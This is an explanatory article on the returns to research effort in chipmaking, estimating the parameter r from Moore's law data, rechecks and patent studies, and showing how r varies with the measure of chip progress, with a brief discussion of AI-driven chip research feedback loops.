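# Returns to research effort in semiconductor progress and the hardware feedback parameter

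## What are returns to hardware research, and why do they matter for AI?

Returns to hardware research are the improvement in computer chips that additional research brings. Chips have improved exponentially since the 1960s, but chip companies have had to do more and more research to keep that going. Economists measure these returns with a parameter, r, which is the number of times chip performance doubles when the total research ever done on chips doubles. Returns matter for AI because AI systems run on chips and could also do the research that improves them. If returns are high enough, better chips would allow more AI research on chips, which would lead to even better chips, with each improvement coming a little sooner than the last.

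### Chips and the people who improve them

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a group of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Its basic element is the transistor, a device that switches between on (1) and off (0), according to *AI Chips*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET. An AI chip is specialised for training or running AI models. Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think* reports that a current Nvidia package holds more than 200 billion transistors.

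Factories make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers by depositing, patterning and etching one layer of material after another. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a policy think tank, counts hundreds of steps. In the patterning steps, ultraviolet light shines through a mask and prints a design onto a light-sensitive coating. Each step treats the whole wafer, so trillions of transistors form at the same time, and a finer pattern fits more of them into the same area.

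A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology, with a name such as "7nm" or "3nm". Designers create each chip for a particular node, using the factory's data about its process. Node names were once tied to the size of real structures on the chip, but Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of that link to around 2014. According to *What "3nm" Actually Means* (Manish KL, 2026), the gate (the part of the transistor that turns the current on and off) is about 12 nanometres long in the "3nm" process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Researchers therefore can't work out the rate of progress from node names, and any estimate of returns needs a quantity that engineers measure.

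The oldest such quantity is the number of transistors on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it. The line implied a doubling every year and 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Ten years later Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, the version now called Moore's law. Intel's *Press Kit* adds that the doubling comes with minimal rise in cost, a condition people often omit. Part of the early gain came from thinner lines. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, gave line widths of about 25 micrometres for the first integrated circuits of 1961 and 5 micrometres for a device of 1975. Lines five times finer in both directions allow roughly 25 times as many components in the same area.

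For several decades, smaller transistors were also faster, and they did not make the chip run hotter. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after the engineer Robert Dennard. If engineers halve every dimension of a transistor and its voltage, four times as many transistors fit in the same area and each can switch twice as fast, so the area performs eight times as many switching events per second. Each event takes an eighth of the energy, so the heat from that area stays the same. This depends on lowering the voltage with every generation, which could not continue because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Shape of Code dates the halt to 2007, when processor clock speeds stopped rising, and by about 2012 the effect had almost disappeared. Transistor counts kept growing, but this no longer brought higher speeds. Designers had to improve performance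 in other ways, by running many processors in parallel and by building specialised circuits such as AI chips.

The research behind all this is spread over several kinds of company:

- Chip designers, such as Nvidia and AMD, work out the circuits. A leading AI chip takes them a year or longer.
- Foundries, of which TSMC is the main example, manufacture other companies' designs and develop the process nodes. Intel and Samsung develop nodes as well as designing chips of their own.
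- Memory makers, such as Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, produce the chips that hold data, including the high-bandwidth memory that sits in stacks beside an AI processor and feeds it quickly.
- Toolmakers build the factory equipment. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the machines that print patterns with light.
- Materials suppliers provide wafers, chemicals and gases of extreme purity.
- Design-software companies sell the programs that turn an abstract circuit into a physical layout.

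The suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials are large industries themselves. SEMI (2026), their trade association, reported 2025 sales of 135.1 billion dollars for equipment and 73.2 billion for materials. American chip companies have spent more than 15 percent of sales on research and development over the past 20 years, among the highest rates of any US industry, according to their trade association, SIA (2025).

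### The idea production function

To get from research spending to a returns parameter, economists use an equation that they call an idea production function. In words, the growth rate of a technology depends on how much research people are doing now and on how far the technology has already come. More research speeds growth up. Past progress usually slows it down, since researchers tend to find the easier improvements first. The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard form in 1995, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey from the research institute Epoch AI, write it in essentially this way:

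$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of the technology, for example transistor density, and the left-hand side is its proportional growth rate. S is research effort, meaning research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives an "effective number of researchers". The constant θ only sets the units. The two exponents carry the economics:

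- λ (lambda), the duplication parameter, describes what happens when many people work at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. Below 1 they produce less than twice, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. Most models assume a value of at most 1.
- β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0 they do not get harder, and a research team of fixed size can keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate for ever. If β is positive, growth under a fixed team slows down, and only a growing team can hold it steady.

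The returns parameter is the ratio of the two:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

To see why this ratio is useful, suppose that technology and effort both grow at steady exponential rates. The left-hand side of the first equation is then constant, so the rise in $S^{\lambda}$ must cancel the fall in $A^{-\beta}$. This requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of technology, so technology grows r times as fast as effort. Cumulative research effort eventually grows at the same rate as effort, so r is also the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

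*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses this second definition, which counts total research effort to date, because the state of a technology depends on all the work that has gone into it. A company that doubles its research staff overnight does not have chips twice as good the next morning. Under this definition, 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 people working for two.

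To illustrate what different values mean, suppose researchers have so far put 1,000 researcher-years into a type of chip, its performance is 100, and λ = 1.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance after another 1,000 researcher-years | 141 | 200 | 800 |
| Researcher-years needed for the first doubling of performance | 3,000 | 1,000 | 260 |
| Researcher-years needed for the second doubling | 12,000 | 2,000 | 327 |
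| Researcher-years needed for the third doubling | 48,000 | 4,000 | 413 |

In every column, each doubling takes more research effort than the one before. The effort needed quadruples each time with r = 0.5, doubles with r = 1, and rises by only 26 percent with r = 3. Even when returns are high, progress gets harder, but slowly compared with how much better the chips become.

### The chip-technology loop

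At present, people do most of the research that improves chips, and better chips do little to increase the number of people doing it. But if AI systems could do the research of companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, better chips would run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would in turn design still better chips. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this the chip technology feedback loop in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). This loop covers the thinking behind better designs, processes and tools, which let the same number of factories make better chips. In the software loop, AI improves AI algorithms and training methods while the chips stay the same. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

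When AI does all the research, r = 1 is the acceleration threshold, above which each doubling of chip performance comes sooner than the last (derived later). Feedbacks from the rest of the economy can add to this loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for further research. Growth in their model becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these feedbacks together outweigh the diminishing returns.

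Applying a past estimate of r to such a loop is complicated because steady growth reveals only the ratio λ/β, not λ and β separately. For example, r = 5 fits both λ = 1 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1. The two pairs predict the same growth as long as effort grows smoothly. But if the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold, growth at first rises tenfold under the first pair and only about threefold under the second. AI might cause such a jump. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) take λ = 1 as their benchmark in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, but they note that duplication could be a bigger problem if research doubled within a year than if it grew gradually. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, past growth rates of output and inputs are enough to determine whether a feedback loop explodes in the conventional model. They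 are much less informative about how quickly it gets going.

### How productivity can fall while returns stay high

Data on Moore's law imply high returns to chip research, with a value of r of about 5, far above the threshold. The best-known finding from the same data is that research productivity has fallen, which might seem to count against any such loop. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort of the same year. They find that it fell by 6.8 percent a year on average for Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, so that the same rate of progress came to require 18 times the effort.

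The equation shows how both can be true. With λ = 1, research productivity is $\theta A^{-\beta}$, which falls at β times the growth rate of the technology. A steep fall can therefore come from a high β, meaning that improvements get harder quickly, or from very fast growth. For chips, the cause is fast growth. A doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year, while research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives β = 0.2, so r = 5.

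On the two measures that Bloom and colleagues report, the productivity of research into corn yields fell by 6.2 and 9.9 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, not far from the figure for chips. But corn yields grew slowly, so β is 4.5 and 7.2, and r is only about 0.2 and 0.14. The US economy as a whole is closer to corn than to chips. Its research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while the technology grew by about 1.5 percent, so β is above 3 and r is roughly 0.3. Of all the cases for which the paper reports diminishing returns, semiconductors show the mildest, apart from one measure of cotton yields on which research productivity rose.

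According to the paper, research productivity in chips fell so far because research effort grew faster there than anywhere else in the economy. Chips are useful in almost every industry, and demand for better ones was strong enough to justify hiring more researchers even as each contributed less to the growth rate. Those researchers used up the easier improvements sooner. If companies had kept their research effort flat, productivity would have fallen much more slowly, but chips today would be far worse.

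Research productivity is defined here in terms of percentage growth, so a team that doubles a chip's density from a million transistors to two million gets the same credit as one that goes from a billion to two billion. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In the invented example with r = 3, ten doublings make the chip about a thousand times better and cut research productivity to a tenth of its starting level. For a company with a fixed number of human researchers, that fall in productivity slows progress. If the researchers are AI systems running on the chips, the thousandfold improvement also increases the number of researchers.

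All of this depends on chips having improved 35 percent a year. If the true rate were half that, with the same growth in research effort, r would be 2.5 instead of 5.

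## How much more research does Moore's law need than in 1971?

Bloom and colleagues estimated that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which implies an r of about 5. They released their estimate in a working paper in 2017, and the 18-fold figure was unchanged when the *American Economic Review* published the study in 2020.

They measured little on the output side. Transistor counts since 1971 form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart, so they assumed that chips improved by 35 percent every year. They add that any slowdown in Moore's law would strengthen their finding that research productivity fell. That is true, but a slowdown would also lower r.

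### Counting the researchers

Bloom and colleagues put most of their work into estimating research effort. They collected data on research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip-equipment makers worldwide, including some that are no longer prominent, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

Bloom and colleagues then converted research spending into a number of "effective researchers" by dividing it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Suppose a company spends 10 million dollars on research in a year when a graduate earns 10,000, and 100 million in a later year when a graduate earns 100,000. Its research effort is 1,000 effective researchers in both years. Laboratories also buy machines and materials, and the method treats that money as if it had hired more people. If the study had adjusted for consumer prices instead, a laboratory with a constant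 staff would appear to grow whenever wages rose faster than prices. As a check, they repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of the graduate wage and got similar results.

A harder problem is that chip companies also do research that has nothing to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues use patents to estimate how much of the spending to exclude. In 1970, 75 percent of Intel's patents were in the international patent class for semiconductor devices, but by 2010 only 8 percent were. The "narrow" version of the estimate counts each company's research spending in proportion to its share of patents in that class. The "broad" version counts all research spending by specialised chip companies like Intel, and uses patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung. Some versions also halve the spending of the conglomerates and of newer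 companies such as Micron and SK Hynix, which focus on memory or other products, in case even their semiconductor patents include research unrelated to Moore's law.

The table shows how much research effort rose under each version, and the value of r that follows.

| Research spending counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
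| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and newer firms halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Broad, conglomerates and newer firms halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

### From an 18-fold rise to r

Growth of 35 percent a year for 43 years increases density about 3.4 million-fold, or about 21.7 doublings. An 18-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.7 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. The last column of the table gives the same ratio using annual rates, with 35 percent divided by the growth rate of effort.

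In the baseline, which assumes λ = 1, companies had to double their research effort about every ten years to sustain Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues also run a robustness check with λ = 3/4, which lowers β to about 0.15 and leaves r at 5.

The Intel rows are a poor guide to the returns of the whole field. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research, so its budget could grow much faster than the industry's. The rows also attribute all the progress in transistor density to Intel and AMD, although both companies built on research done elsewhere. Even in this extreme case, r is well above the threshold of 1. For r to be 1 with the same growth in density, research effort would have had to rise by a factor of 3.4 million. Mistakes in counting researchers could therefore change r a lot, but they are very unlikely to push it below 1 on their own.

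All of these values use the growth of annual effort, but r is defined by cumulative effort. The two grow at the same rate only if effort had already been rising by about 7 percent a year for a long time before 1971, which would make cumulative effort by 1971 about 15 times annual effort in 1971. Integrated circuits were only about a decade old, so the total may well have been smaller. If it was five times annual effort, and effort then grew smoothly, cumulative effort rose about 52-fold by 2014 and r is about 3.8.

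### What the spending data could miss

Bloom and colleagues consider two errors especially important. One is omitting research from the early years. If the data cover the industry of 2014 well but leave out many of the companies that did research in 1971, effort will seem to have grown more than it did, and the estimate of r will be too low.

In an earlier draft from January 2017, before they had patent data, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had risen 78-fold. Their estimates ranged from 25-fold to 89-fold, excluding the rows for Intel and AMD. The estimate for Intel alone was 1,265-fold. They noted that the figures left out large companies like AT&T and IBM, whose chip research they were trying to estimate from patents. Intel's share of the industry's 1971 research was 2.7 percent in the draft and 0.4 percent in the later version, which suggests that the revised total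 for 1971 was several times larger. The draft's baseline gives an r of about 3.5, so the better count of old research budgets and the other changes together raised r by about half.

The other error comes from spillovers, which are advances in other fields that improve chips. A discovery in materials science, for example, might improve a chip without costing the chip industry anything. Bloom and colleagues argue that spillovers don't threaten their result, because outside help would make chip research look more productive over time, and they find that it became less productive. In the draft, they add that if spillovers were larger in the 1970s than later, the fall in productivity would partly reflect the decline in spillovers, but they knew of no evidence for such a decline.

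Spillovers matter more for r than for the question Bloom and colleagues asked. If some of the 35 percent annual growth came from research outside the industry, dividing all of it by the growth of chip research overstates the return to chip research. For example, if outside research supplied a fifth of the growth, r for chip research alone would be about 4. An AI system that did only the work of chip companies would get this lower return.

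Conversely, companies may have shifted their own research towards other goals. Research on power use or specialised circuits, for instance, may be valuable without adding transistors.

*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter on the economics of innovation, considers whether such a shift could explain the whole fall in productivity. The share of chip research aimed at density would have had to fall from 100 percent in 1970 to about 5 percent in 2015, which the article describes as hard to believe. A smaller shift is easy to believe, though, and would still affect r. If the share fell by half, effort aimed at density rose only ninefold and r is about 6.8.

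Finally, research productivity can fall for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that, across the economy, established companies may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and governments may have cut back on basic research. If either applies to chips, some of the extra effort did not go into harder problems, and the returns to well-directed research are higher than the estimate implies.

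### Rechecking with different companies

The blog Nintil reexamined the study's spending data and found that Intel dominates them. Some of the other large spenders, such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, seem to have little to do with putting more transistors on a processor. Intel may therefore have become less productive at chip research while the field as a whole did not. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold and AMD's only 2.4-fold, before adjusting for wages. Yet over roughly the next four years, AMD's processors improved about sixfold on a speed test, compared with 1.5-fold for Intel's.

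That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because AMD had stopped making its own chips and relied on TSMC. Its budget therefore no longer included the cost of developing manufacturing processes, while Intel still paid for both chip design and process development, and its new process nodes were late. AMD may also have benefited from catching up with techniques that Intel had pioneered.

Nintil therefore tried a cleaner test that excludes chip designers and counts only TSMC and the equipment makers. Their combined spending rose a little over 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Graduate wages nearly doubled over the same period, so research effort rose about eightfold. Nintil concludes that the original result stands, because Bloom and colleagues' narrow estimate is also eightfold.

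But the narrow estimate covers 43 years, and Nintil's covers only 20. An eightfold rise in 20 years is growth of about 10.5 percent a year, more than twice the rate in the narrow estimate. If Moore's law held, density doubled about ten times in that time while effort doubled about three times, which gives an r of about 3.3, compared with 7.3 for the narrow estimate. (Nintil puts the increase in density at 404-fold, by compounding 35 percent once a year. A doubling every two years gives 1,024-fold.) Adjusting for consumer prices instead of wages makes the rise in effort about tenfold, not the 8.3-fold that Nintil reports, and lowers r to about 3.

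The lower value doesn't necessarily mean that returns fell, because TSMC was only eight years old in 1995 and some of its growth came from taking over work that other manufacturers used to do. The Intel rows have a more serious version of this problem. The recheck supports the claim that research productivity declined, since the decline remains when Intel is left out, but it gives much less support to a particular value of r.

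### Is exponential growth the right benchmark?

Some critics accept the data but object to the word "harder". DeLong's *Must-Read* (2017) is a short comment on an early draft that reported a 25-fold rise in research effort. He finds it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. He counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add as much density as all the previous ones combined, so he is not surprised that it would need 25 times as many researchers as the first.

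DeLong's objection is about how to describe the numbers, and it barely changes r. His figures, 25 doublings of density for a 25-fold rise in effort, give an r of about 5.4. In the published figures, density rose 3.4 million-fold and effort 18-fold, so in absolute terms an effective researcher in 2014 added about 190,000 times as much density in a year as one in 1971.

How good the returns to chip research look depends on the benchmark. If a fixed team produced steady exponential growth, β would be 0. If it could add only the same number of transistors every year, β and r would both be 1. The estimate of β for chips is 0.2, much closer to the first case, so returns have declined relative to exponential growth but are remarkably good relative to linear growth.

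What's New Under the Sun uses the example of cooks who invent recipes to explain why economists start with exponential growth. If the cooks find one new recipe a year, the stock grows by 10 percent when there are ten recipes and by only 1 percent when there are a hundred. Many growth models assume that a constant amount of real research resources, including equipment, produces a constant flow of ideas like this. But as the economy grows, the same number of researchers get better computers and instruments, so their real resources increase. Under some further assumptions, this increase is just enough for a constant number of researchers to produce steady exponential growth, a prediction that the data on chips contradict.

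Nintil asks why problems would get harder faster than tools improve, but offers no good explanation. The parameter β doesn't explain it either, because it only describes the net effect of harder problems and better tools in the past, and the balance between them could change. Nintil also suggests that steady progress from exponentially growing research may be how science has always worked, which would mean that the models are wrong and that research is not in trouble. For chips, an r of 5 is compatible with both interpretations.

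### Do patents tell a different story?

A more recent challenge comes from data on patents. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that earlier studies conflated how many ideas a given amount of research produces with how much growth those ideas bring. A decline in either could reduce growth per researcher.

To separate them, they matched US patents to census records of American businesses from 1977 onwards. They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by 2012–2016. Among publicly listed companies, patents per dollar fell, but even there citations and "breakthrough" patents (the top 5 percent by a text-based measure of novelty) rose relative to research spending. When a company increased its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent in the late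 1970s and by 4.8 percent at the end of the period. These are correlations, so they do not prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents.

Fort and colleagues also found evidence for the second link. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship became stronger over time. They conclude that falling research productivity within firms is not what held back US growth, and suggest that ideas may now spread less easily between companies.

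If this is right, it weakens the general claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It has much less bearing on chips, for several reasons:

- The results pool companies from all industries. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from above 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s, so much of the later patenting happened in other sectors.
- The study excludes patents without an owner located in the United States, and so probably misses much of the research at TSMC, Samsung and ASML.
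- A patent is not a fixed amount of progress. Chip companies could produce more patents per dollar while each patent added less to transistor density.

The two studies adjust for inflation differently, but this probably doesn't explain their different results. Fort and colleagues use consumer prices, which have risen more slowly than graduate wages, so their research inputs grow faster than they would if adjusted for wages, as Bloom and colleagues do. Adjusting for wages would make the rise in patents per unit of research larger. Fort and colleagues also accept that research within one technology can have diminishing returns, citing Bloom and colleagues' sector studies as evidence. In their own data, breakthrough patents surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell back as those fields matured.

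One of their criticisms does apply to chips. The standard model can always fit the data if economists choose a different β for each sector and period. The Moore's law estimate compares one average growth rate with another, so any two positive rates would yield some value of r, and the calculation doesn't test whether r stayed the same between 1971 and 2014. The values of 5.1 for the whole industry since 1971 and 3.3 for TSMC and its equipment makers since 1995 might reflect a real fall in returns, or only the different companies in the two samples. Both series end by 2015, before the boom in AI chips.

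## What should count as progress in chips?

The value of r depends as much on the measure of chip progress as on the count of researchers, because r is the growth rate of the output metric divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimates so far all use transistor counts, but buyers care about speed, cost and energy use, which have improved at very different rates. The same research budgets can therefore give an r of 8 or an r below 1, depending on the metric.

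Published growth rates can also be either continuous or annual. The 35 percent and 6.8 percent in the Moore's law estimate are continuous rates, which compound at every moment. Most figures for AI hardware are annual rates, which compare one year with the next. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 49 percent a year is a continuous rate of 40 percent. Dividing 40 percent by the 6.8 percent growth in research effort gives an r of 5.9, whereas using the annual 49 percent would overstate r as 7.2.

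### Transistors

Bloom and colleagues write about the density of chips, but they use the trend in transistors per chip, which also rises when chips get larger. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres of silicon. One of its largest server processors of 2014 had about 5.6 billion on 660 square millimetres. The count rose about 2.4 million-fold, but the chip was also 55 times larger, so transistors per square millimetre rose only about 44,000-fold. That is a continuous growth rate of 25 percent a year, which lowers r from 5.1 to 3.7. Making large chips with few defects is also an achievement, so the higher figure is defensible, but it describes growth in transistors per chip rather than density.

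Neither count includes cost. Suppose a new process node doubles density every two years, but processing a wafer costs 50 percent more each time. The cost per transistor then falls by only a quarter per node, and r is 2.1. Cost per transistor leaves out what the transistors do, and this omission has mattered more since Dennard scaling ended.

### Speed, energy and memory

Single-thread speed is how fast a processor works through one sequence of instructions. It grew 52 percent a year in the 1980s but only 3 percent a year by 2018, according to a lecture by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson that Peake summarises in *AI Chip Architectures*. Those rates give an r of 6.2 and 0.4. On this metric alone, returns to chip research appear to have collapsed. But AI models mostly multiply matrices, and a chip can split that work into many parts and do them at once. Hennessy and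 Patterson's example was Google's first TPU, an AI chip with 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor when running neural networks.

The usual measure for AI chips is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on fractional numbers a chip can do per second. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds that FLOP/s grew 36 percent a year for calculations with 16-bit numbers. This is performance per chip, so a bigger, more expensive chip scores higher even if it is no better value.

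Price-performance corrects for that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that it has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. That covers only three years, but a longer comparison gives nearly the same result. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is growth of about 49 percent a year, or a continuous rate of 40 percent.

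Purchase price leaves out electricity, which matters most where a data centre can buy more chips but lacks the power to run them. The relevant metric there is FLOP per joule, or equivalently FLOP/s per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (2026) reports an improvement of roughly 40 percent a year. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which covers only the leading chips.

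Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second. It often limits inference, the running of a trained model, because the chip has to load all the model weights in use to generate each token (a word or part of one). Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* estimates that a chip serving few users does one or two operations for every byte it loads, although it is designed to do 200 or 300. More FLOP/s would not help such a chip. An older Epoch AI survey, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, found that bandwidth per chip grew 18 percent a year, doubling every 4.1 years. Recent chips have improved faster. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 3.35 terabytes per second for Nvidia's H100 and 8 for the B200, which followed about two years later.

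The total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown much faster, at 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Most of that growth comes from making more chips, so it belongs to the chip-production loop and cannot be used to estimate returns to chip technology.

### Price indexes

Economists also measure progress by how fast the price of a chip of constant quality falls. If the price of a given level of performance halves, a dollar buys twice as much performance, so a price index can be converted into an output metric.

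It is difficult to hold quality constant when measuring chip prices. Suppose a chip sells for 300 dollars, and a year later the same company offers one that is twice as fast for the same price. A matched-model index follows the price of each model over time. If the company cuts the old chip's price to 150 dollars, the index correctly falls by half. If it leaves the price at 300 dollars, the index doesn't change, even though buyers can now get twice the speed for the same price. A hedonic index avoids this problem by estimating how price depends on a chip's characteristics, then comparing the prices of chips of equal quality across years.

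The choice of price index made a large difference for microprocessors. The official US producer price index, which uses matched models, fell by 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, built a hedonic index that fell by 43 percent a year. The two indexes had moved together until 2004. Byrne and colleagues trace the gap to Intel, the dominant producer, whose list prices for existing chips became much slower to change over the 2000s. The official index gives an r of 1.2, and the hedonic index gives 8.3.

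Hedonic indexes give conflicting results, however, on whether price declines slowed. Another hedonic index for Intel's desktop processors, which draws on both list prices and retail transactions, shows price declines slowing markedly over about a decade, and price data for other kinds of chip also show a slowdown. Most of the evidence against a slowdown comes from Intel's microprocessors, whose prices may not have followed those of the rest of the industry. An r of 8.3 is therefore best read as the top of a wide range.

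### Number formats

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Fewer bits mean less precision, but the arithmetic needs fewer transistors, so a chip can do more of it per second. If a manufacturer reports its new chip's speed using fewer bits per number than it used for its old chip, it will show a large gain, but some of that gain will come from the change in format rather than from better transistors.

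Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the B200 does 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations. That is a ninefold gain in operations per second, but only a 2.3-fold gain after multiplying each rate by the number of bits in each number, because the B200's numbers are a quarter as long. Epoch AI uses this correction in its price-performance series. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids the problem by counting only 32-bit operations, but this misses much of what designers have done for AI, since modern training typically uses lower precision.

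If a model works as well with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, the ninefold gain is real for its users. Each weight also takes up a quarter of the memory. But the trend can't be projected far forward, because going from 16 bits to 4 is two halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. If the switch took six years, it would add 23 percentage points to the continuous growth rate and 3.4 to r, and very little of that could continue.

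### Selling price and production cost

Price-performance can improve because a chip costs less to make or because its seller accepts a smaller margin. Only the first is technical progress.

The Epoch AI series values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, because Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's GB300 offers only 2.3 times as much. The TPU leads partly because the prices of Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit margin. The series is also an average weighted by spending, so it would rise if buyers moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, even if nobody designed anything new.

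A rough calculation shows how much r can depend on whether progress is measured against selling prices or component costs. In the same data, buyers spent about $120 billion on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, and the average dollar bought 91 percent more performance in 2025. Total performance therefore rose about 3.1-fold. Spending on chip components rose about 2.4-fold, from $22 billion to $52 billion, according to Epoch AI figures that Tech Jacks Solutions reports. Performance per dollar of components thus rose by only about a third. Taken alone, that year would give an r of about 4 on component costs and 9.5 on selling prices.

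The two datasets cover slightly different chips, and companies buy components some time before they sell the finished product, so the gap may be smaller than this. Component costs also include the margins of memory makers and foundries, so they aren't pure production costs.

### Peak performance and useful work

FLOP/s figures usually come from a chip's specification sheet and give its theoretical maximum. Well-optimised AI workloads typically reach 35 to 50 percent of that maximum, and other workloads only 10 to 20 percent. A constant share would not affect growth rates or r, but the share changes as designers improve memory and the links between chips.

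*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that takes memory and communication between chips into account. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports the main result, that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks in many steps. The GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. Some of the difference comes from the system around the chip. Connecting these processors in groups of 72 instead of eight gives each one about 1.9 times the capacity, without any change to the chip itself.

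Software complicates such measurements. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes an AI-optimised program that reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on the same B200 chips. A series that compares new chips running new software with old chips running old software therefore counts software gains as hardware progress. The extreme case is the price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds has fallen five- to tenfold a year. That would give an r between 24 and 34, but the fall also reflects better algorithms and economic forces such as competition.

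Even with fixed software, a system's useful output depends on how fast each user needs responses. In tests that Nexithon Technologies describes, Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, produced about 48,900 tokens per second when it served 1,536 requests at once, but each request got only 32. When it served five requests, each got 161 tokens per second and the total was about 800. The larger load therefore produced 61 times the total output at a fifth of the speed per user. A fair comparison between generations of hardware has to hold the speed per user constant.

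### The value of r for each metric

The table holds the growth of research effort at 6.8 percent a year and changes only the output metric. For price indexes, the annual rate is the growth in what a dollar buys.

| Output metric | Annual growth | Continuous growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 42% | 35% | 5.1 |
| Transistors per area, two Intel processors, 1971–2014 | 28% | 25% | 3.7 |
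| Cost per transistor, invented example | 15% | 14% | 2.1 |
| Single-thread speed, 1980s | 52% | 42% | 6.2 |
| Single-thread speed, 2018 | 3% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Microprocessor prices, official index, 2008–2013 | 9% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Microprocessor prices, hedonic index, 2008–2013 | 75% | 56% | 8.3 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per AI chip | 36% | 31% | 4.5 |
| FLOP per joule, leading AI chips | 40% | 34% | 4.9 |
| Memory bandwidth per AI chip, older trend | 18% | 17% | 2.5 |
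| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 40% | 5.9 |

These values show how sensitive r is to the metric, but they are not estimates of r for AI chips, because the research growth rate comes from 1971–2014 and most of the AI hardware figures are more recent. If the research behind AI chips has grown by 20 percent a year, for instance, the last row would give an r of 2.

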